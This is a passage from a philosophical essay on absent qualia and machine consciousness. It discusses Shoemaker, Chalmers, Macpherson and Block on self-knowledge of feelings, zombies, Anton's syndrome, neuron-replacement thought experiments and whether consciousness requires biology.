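David Chalmers also denies that a duplicate would share our beliefs about feelings, but he doesn't give the duplicate a special experience of absence. In Chalmers (2003), *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, he deliberately makes Shoemaker's challenge harder to meet by considering exact physical copies of us that feel nothing and assuming, for the sake of argument, that feelings have no physical effects. Block's reply is unavailable on that assumption because it gives the feel of pain a causal role.

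Chalmers argues that an experience can be *part* of a belief about it. He uses the thought experiment of Mary, a scientist who leaves a colourless room and sees red for the first time. When she attends to her experience and thinks that it is like *this*, the quality of the experience becomes part of her concept. Her zombie twin has no experience to supply that part, so the twin's concept is empty. The twin's thought is therefore false or has no content, and it is not the belief that Mary has.

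If this is right, Shoemaker's causal requirement on knowledge is mistaken, though Block had been willing to accept that nobody could know about a feature that made no difference to a state's effects. Chalmers holds that being part of a belief is a closer connection than causing it, so if causing a belief can support knowledge, being part of it can too. He adds that people are *acquainted* with their experiences, meaning they have a direct relation to them that can justify beliefs about them.

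Shoemaker could ask how Mary knows that her concept isn't empty. Her twin is just as confident, and Chalmers grants that people can be wrong about whether a belief of theirs is of this special kind. Chalmers answers that acquaintance may let Mary rule out every possibility in which the quality is absent. He says she doesn't also have to be certain about what makes her certain. Whether this answer satisfies readers depends on whether they already think experience gives people that sort of access.

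Chalmers's account also applies less easily to the belief that matters most to Shoemaker, who needs only the general belief that one's state has *some* feel. Two people who see colours differently can share that belief, so its content cannot depend on any particular colour quality. Chalmers thinks it plausible that having experiences at all, or being able to have them, helps give the general concept its content, and that a zombie's version is therefore empty too. He gives less support for this than for his claim about Mary.

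### Blind people who say that they can see

Philosophers usually illustrate mistakes of this kind with imaginary beings, but Macpherson thinks some real people make a similar one. People with *Anton's syndrome* are blind but say they can see. When they fail to identify something, they may blame poor light or the wrong glasses.

She quotes from a case that Goldenberg, Müllbacher and Nowak published in 1995. The patient, H. S., told her doctor she could see his head and his white coat, and he was wearing one, as doctors often do. He covered his face with a black fan, and she said she could see his face, which had a slight tan. He opened and shut a pair of scissors, and she asked whether they were scissors, admitting she had guessed a little. He then silently hid them under the table, and she said she could still see them, with the handles at the top and the blades below.

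The usual explanation is that these patients have some sort of visual experience, perhaps a mental image, and that a fault in their reasoning keeps them believing that they are seeing. Macpherson suggests instead that they have no visual experience and *confabulate*, which means that they make up an account from what they hear and already know, without realizing it.

Part of her evidence comes from Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which blind people have vivid visual hallucinations. In one study, 49 patients (82%) said they always knew at once that what they saw was unreal. So having a visual experience doesn't by itself explain why a blind person would believe they can see. The point is strengthened by the fact that Anton's patients, who believe they can see, tend to describe their experiences as vague or blurred.

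Macpherson also points out that H. S.'s experiences would be very odd if they matched her reports. Scissors would suddenly appear when she heard a snipping noise, and the letters on a book would become clearer as the doctor asked leading questions. Most people would find this disturbing and mention it, but Anton's patients don't. Macpherson calls the evidence suggestive but not conclusive. Goldenberg's team thought that telling H. S. about an object could produce a visual sensation in her, and she insisted that her sensations were visual.

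If Macpherson is right, a person can seem to judge sincerely that she is having an experience she isn't having. Ersatz pain is a problem for self-knowledge because it has this feature. But Macpherson doesn't claim that H. S. has an ersatz visual experience, and Shoemaker could accept everything she says about the case, because H. S.'s state doesn't do what seeing does. The doctor could show this by hiding a pair of scissors, but no test of behaviour would reveal that a pain was ersatz.

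### Judgments and pseudo-judgments

To explain how we can know about our feelings despite such cases, Macpherson borrows an idea from the philosophy of perception. *Disjunctivists* about perception hold that seeing a tree and hallucinating one are different kinds of mental state, even if the person hallucinating can't tell. Macpherson doesn't accept this view of perception, but she defends a similar view of introspection.

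She says that when someone in pain introspects, the feel of the pain becomes part of their judgment that they are in a state with a feel. That judgment can't exist without the feel, so a zombie forms only a *pseudo-judgment*, which it cannot distinguish from the real judgment by reflection. H. S. also forms a pseudo-judgment when she reports a visual experience. If either of them introspects a pseudo-judgment, they form another one.

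Macpherson argues that even if people with pseudo-judgments can't tell that they aren't genuine, it doesn't follow that people with genuine judgments can't know that they are. A sober person can often know that they are sober, even though someone very drunk may have no idea that they are drunk. Similarly, you can know that you are alive, although you won't be able to know that you are dead, and people who are awake can sometimes know it, even though dreamers often can't tell that they are dreaming.

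If introspection works like this, the second premise of Nobuhara's version is false, because you can know that you have a feeling even though someone without one couldn't discover the lack. But drink and sleep damage a person's ability to judge, and death ends it, whereas a zombie reasons as well as its human counterpart on any test. So Macpherson can't blame a general impairment for the zombie's failure to discover that it lacks feelings. She has to say that the feeling itself gives us our knowledge, and a sceptic about her theory will want more support for that than the comparison with drunkenness provides.

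On Macpherson's theory, Shoemaker is right about some zombies and wrong about others. *Unlimited* zombies would share our whole functional role, including the introspective judgment that we have feelings. Macpherson agrees with Shoemaker that these are impossible, because a being without feelings can't make that judgment. *Limited* zombies share a less detailed role, in which pain causes some intermediate state that leads the person to say "I'm in pain". She thinks these are possible, and that people who believe they can conceive of unlimited zombies are actually conceiving of limited ones.

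The agreement about unlimited zombies may not help functionalism much. A functionalist definition of pain has to replace the word "judgment" with a variable, so it requires only that pain cause *some* state with the right further effects. A limited zombie's pseudo-judgment could meet that requirement. So if limited zombies are possible, the definition may count a being that feels nothing as being in pain.

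Shoemaker's best answer is that a state with all the causes and effects of a judgment *is* that judgment. On this view, limited zombies would be unlimited ones, and the problem about self-knowledge would return. He had already argued that the general belief that one has some feel could be defined functionally if other beliefs can. Chalmers and Macpherson reject such a definition for beliefs about experience. The dispute has therefore moved from whether a functional role is enough for pain to whether it is enough for *believing* that one is in pain. Macpherson says she could call pseudo-judgments a very different sort of judgment and keep her main points, but she would then have to rely more heavily on her claim that only we can tell which sort we are making.

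### Does the argument also rule out inverted qualia?

Nobuhara thinks that Shoemaker's argument, if it works, also rules out inverted qualia, which Shoemaker was willing to allow. Someone with inverted qualia might have a state that has the functional role of pain but feels like an itch. This person would believe "I'm in pain", just as you do when something hurts. If sharing a belief with someone who has ersatz pain would stop you from knowing that you feel anything, then sharing one with this person should stop you from knowing that what you feel is pain and not an itch. But you do know this, so such a person should be impossible too.

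One could defend the possibility of inverted qualia by saying that the two beliefs differ in content. The other person's word "pain" regularly goes with the itchy feel, so perhaps their belief is about that feel and is true. Nobuhara replies that a defender of absent qualia can say the same. Perhaps the duplicate's belief that its state "has a feel" is about some other property that its ersatz states share, in which case its belief and ours are both true. He leaves open whether beliefs with the same functional role can differ in content like this, but argues that Shoemaker can't use the idea to defend inverted qualia and then reject it as a defense of absent qualia.

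Shoemaker could answer that his argument never required people to know which particular feel a state has. The person with the itchy pain is right to believe that their state feels like *something*, and on the ordinary understanding of that belief, someone with ersatz pain is wrong to believe this of theirs. Nobuhara would not accept this answer, because he thinks that people know by introspection that a state has some feel only by knowing *which* feel it has. On his view, nobody notices that a tooth feels like something and then has to find out whether it hurts.

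## Must a machine that is functionally equivalent to a person be conscious?

If Shoemaker is right, what a machine is made of can't by itself stop it from feeling pain. Block (1995), in *Qualia*, asks whether there would be anything it was like to be a robot that is computationally identical to a human being. Engineers could in principle build one if people have a complete computational description, as cognitive scientists assume. Shoemaker would have to answer yes to Block's question, provided that the robot's states were functionally identical to ours and produced the same beliefs about how they feel. The robot's experiences could still feel different from ours, since he allows inverted qualia.

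If Block's 1980 paper refutes Shoemaker's argument, it removes one reason for thinking that the robot must feel something, but it gives no reason for thinking that the robot feels nothing. Even a proof that absent qualia are possible wouldn't settle whether the robot feels anything. It would show that some possible duplicate lacks feelings, but the laws of nature might still guarantee that every duplicate anyone could actually build has them.

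### Machines that only talk like people

In 1981 Block described a machine, now known as Blockhead, that can hold a conversation by looking up its answers, but which he thinks has "the intelligence of a toaster". Pautz and Stoljar quote his account in the introduction to a 2019 collection on Block's work. Programmers first record every sensible conversation of a certain length. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second sentence. After the person's next sentence, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on. The list would be enormous, but Block's argument requires only that such a machine be conceptually possible.

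Although Blockhead is behaviourally equivalent to a person, at least in typed conversation, it isn't functionally equivalent, because it has no internal state that interacts with worry, memory and the wish for relief the way pain does in us. Shoemaker's conclusion therefore doesn't apply to it, and a functionalist can agree with Block that it feels nothing.

Today's chatbots are not lookup tables, but we can't tell from their conversation alone whether they share a person's internal organization. In January 2026, Block told the physicist Sean Carroll on Carroll's podcast *Mindscape* that language models learn from human writing, much of it from a first-person point of view. He would find it far more convincing if a system trained on text with no first-person point of view still expressed one. Even that would not be proof, since a functional duplicate with ersatz states would presumably pass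 the test too.

### How much of a person must the machine copy?

Because functional identity is relative to a psychological theory, a machine can duplicate a person on one description and not on another. It might share:

- **the causal relations that common sense recognizes**;
- **the relations in a complete scientific psychology**, including ones that nobody has discovered yet;
- **the organization of the brain neuron by neuron**, so that each neuron has a counterpart that affects its neighbours in the same way.

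In *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, Block (2002) calls a machine of the first sort a superficial functional isomorph. His example is Commander Data, the *Star Trek* android, whom he imagines with a brain of silicon chips. Functionalists who take their definitions from common sense have to say that Data feels pain, but those who wait for a complete psychology to supply the definitions can say that he doesn't, if his chips process information differently from our brains.

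The philosopher William Lycan wanted functional roles to include human physiology and the purposes for which our mental states evolved, to exclude odd cases such as a national economy that happened to be organized like a mind. Block had already rejected physiological definitions as chauvinistic, and he calls a functionalism that doesn't allow for different hardware "functionalism in name only".

According to Pautz and Stoljar, Block thinks a functional account of beliefs and desires is correct, so Data would have both, and only his experiences are in doubt. Data would then believe he was in pain whenever he was in the state that plays the role of pain, which is the kind of case Shoemaker found intolerable. Block accepts that we may not be able to find out whether such a belief is true. He wrote that we have "no conception of a ground of rational belief" about whether Data is conscious.

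### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers 1995) argues that a system that duplicates a conscious being's organization in enough detail would have exactly the same sort of experiences. Chalmers describes a system's organization by listing its components, the states each can be in, and how each state depends on earlier states and on inputs. The description must be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. He thinks the level of neurons is probably detailed enough for a brain.

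Chalmers makes a claim about the laws of nature. Unlike Shoemaker, he allows that absent qualia are logically possible, so his conclusion can't be used to defend the view that pain is identical to a functional state. He calls his position "nonreductive functionalism": in our world, the right functional organization is always accompanied by experience, but experience may be something more than organization. The claim about natural law is enough for anyone who wants to know whether an actual machine feels anything.

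His first argument goes like this:

1. Suppose that Robot, a silicon duplicate of Chalmers, feels nothing.
2. Replace one of Chalmers's neurons with a chip that responds to the same signals in the same way. Replace a neighbouring neuron, then another, until only chips remain.
3. The first system in this series is conscious and the last, which is a copy of Robot, isn't. So at some point consciousness either vanishes all at once or fades away.
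4. If it vanishes all at once, replacing a single neuron can wipe out a whole field of experience. That would take a sudden break in the laws of nature unlike any that we know of.
5. If it fades, there is a system partway along, Joe, with washed-out experiences. At a basketball game Joe sees faded pink where Chalmers would see bright red, and has a slight twinge in place of a throbbing headache. But he describes vivid colours and a bad headache, because his organization is the same as Chalmers's.
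6. So Joe is conscious and rational, and yet wrong about almost everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe, and concludes that Robot probably does have experiences.

Chalmers's argument, like Shoemaker's, relies on the strangeness of being wrong about one's own feelings. But Chalmers concedes that a being with no experience at all might be this badly mistaken, since in a sense there is nobody there to be wrong, so he needs a case in which somebody still feels something.

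John Searle describes such a case differently. As the chips go in, the patient realizes that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head could produce the new belief that he is going blind, because the remaining neurons work just as they did before and the chips do what the neurons they replaced did.

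Chalmers also imagines tiny people taking over from the neurons, and then doubling up on their tasks until a single person does everything with the help of written records. He thinks this system would have experiences, although the person keeping the records needn't share them. The system resembles Block's duplicate with the little man in its head, except that Chalmers's record-keeper has to track the state of every neuron separately, while Block's little man has one number on a blackboard for the state of the whole person. Block's duplicate therefore doesn't copy the organization that Chalmers thinks matters, so Chalmers could accept that it feels nothing.

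### Switching between two circuits

Chalmers's second argument is against inverted qualia. He imagines that he sees red where his silicon duplicate sees blue, and that between them is a series of systems, each with another tenth of the brain replaced by chips. Experience can't change from red to blue in ten steps that are all too small to notice, so two neighbouring systems must have noticeably different experiences. He then imagines installing the second system's silicon circuit in the first system's head as a backup, with a switch that determines which circuit is in use.

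Flipping the switch changes the experience of an apple from red to blue, and flipping it again brings back the red. Chalmers calls these "dancing qualia". But since both circuits do the same job, the person behaves as usual and notices nothing, even while staring at the apple. Chalmers thinks this is even harder to believe than Joe's case. The argument also works against absent qualia if the experiences switch between vivid and faint instead. Chalmers originally considered it the stronger of his two arguments, but Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports that he now prefers the one about fading.

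The switching argument doesn't rule out differences that are too slight to notice, or unattended differences at the edge of vision. Chalmers replies that it would be odd if only these were possible. He also says that if someone performed the experiment, the subject would report no change and become more convinced that organization determines experience. But because the organization is preserved, the subject would give that report whether or not the experience changed, so the report couldn't help anyone decide whether it had.

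### Could Joe be wrong about what he feels?

The philosopher Michael Tye also used silicon replacement to argue that a person would still be conscious after chips had replaced all their neurons. Block accepts that people can be badly wrong about their experiences. In his 2019 reply to Tye, he appealed to *anosognosia for hemiplegia*, a condition in which people deny that one side of their body is paralysed. Phillips (2020), in a review of *Blockheads! Essays on Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, quotes Block as calling it a "useful corrective" to the idea that experience and beliefs about experience cannot differ greatly. Block also complained that Tye appealed to "plausibility" at every crucial point, and counted ten uses of the word and its variants.

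Chalmers had considered a similar objection in 1995, about blind people who deny that they are blind. He answered that their reasoning is impaired, while Joe's works as well as anyone's. According to Mogensen, Block responded in 2023 that Joe can naturally be said to have something wrong with him too, since his introspection gives him false results. Chalmers says that Joe is healthy because he is functionally identical to a healthy person, but Block regards this as begging the question, because it assumes that only functional differences can count as defects.

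This seems right, but Joe's condition is much stranger than the denial of paralysis, because no behavioural test would detect it, just as none would detect ersatz pain. Mogensen thinks Block has found a gap in the argument but suspects someone may be able to repair it.

Mogensen's own response is that Joe needn't have faded experiences. Suppose a vivid experience is a pattern of activity across the whole brain. As chips replace neurons, it becomes less and less clear whether the pattern still counts as *brain* activity, just as it can be unclear whether a man with thinning hair is bald. On this view, it is indeterminate whether Joe still has the original vivid experience, and he definitely has no other. So Joe doesn't mistake dim experiences for bright ones, and there is no exact point at which his experience disappears. Many philosophers, including Chalmers, doubt that it can be indeterminate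 whether someone is conscious. Mogensen considers his assumption about whole-brain patterns the weakest part of his response.

Others doubt that silicon could do everything neurons do, and Mogensen cites work by Rosa Cao and Peter Godfrey-Smith to support this doubt. Chalmers can accept it, because he claims only that if something has the same organization as a conscious brain, it has the same experiences. But if no silicon system can have that organization, we can't use his principle to determine whether silicon machines are conscious.

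### Block's case for biology

In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (*Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, 2026), Block now defends a positive suggestion about what consciousness might require. "Meat" is a joking name for biological tissue. He argues against *computational functionalism*, the view that performing certain computations is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness.

The paper relies on the distinction between a role and its realizer. Glass and cast iron are both fragile, meaning they break when struck, but glass breaks because of its disordered molecular structure and cast iron because of tiny cracks. Similarly, the brain and a computer might perform the same computations by different mechanisms, and consciousness might depend on the mechanisms. In *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness*, Block (2001) had already distinguished functionalists, who identify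 consciousness with a role, from physicalists, who identify it with whatever implements the role.

Block told Carroll that he isn't claiming that the material itself matters. Neurons work by moving charged atoms such as potassium and calcium, and he thinks other substances might support a similar mechanism. He also said that computation might not be enough for consciousness, since a computer can carry out the computations that describe a liquid freezing without anything in it freezing. Reasoning may be different, since a machine that performs the right computations is arguably reasoning. Block thinks nobody knows whether consciousness is more like reasoning or freezing.

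His main candidate is the brain's mixture of electrical and chemical signals, which are electrical within a neuron but mostly chemical between neurons. Comb jellies, which may have been the first animals, have an almost entirely electrical nervous system during at least part of their lives, and they did not give rise to more complex animals. The animals usually considered candidates for consciousness, from insects to mammals, use both. Block calls this idea a speculation and says the evidence about the earliest animals is unsettled. He also considers a simpler explanation, that chemical signals may just make learning and control more flexible. In that case they would help animals compute, and a machine might do the same computations without them.

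This goes well beyond the 1980 paper, whose reply to Shoemaker could succeed even if biology were irrelevant to consciousness. Still, the new suggestion fits Block's earlier example of the hydraulic computer, since chemical signals might play the role in our feelings that the fluid plays in that machine. This comparison is an inference from the two works, and he does not make it in the interview.

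The usual objection is that Block hasn't identified the mechanism. *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, raises it and attributes a similar complaint to the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau. The blogger adds that every realizer has its own causal role at a lower level. A chemical signal, for instance, makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. If other substances could do this equally well, as Block allows, a functionalist can say that what matters is still what the mechanism does, described in finer detail. Block answers that at some lower level the mechanisms are no longer computational. But Phillips asks why we should stop at biology, since we are also made of elementary particles and also process information.

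These objections leave the suggestion without much support, but they don't refute it. Block told Carroll that he had no strong evidence for it. He said we can judge whether a machine or an animal is conscious only by extrapolating from ourselves, either from the computations we perform or from the mechanisms underneath. The first approach tends to favour attributing consciousness to sophisticated AI, and the second to simple animals. He knew no reason to prefer either approach, so he gave each a probability of 50%. A functionalist could reply that a hypothesis with an unidentified mechanism deserves a probability below 50%.

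Finding the mechanism would also be unusually difficult. If researchers replaced the chemical signals in someone's brain with electronic ones and kept each signal's role the same, the person would report the same feelings as before, even if Block were right and the feelings had gone.
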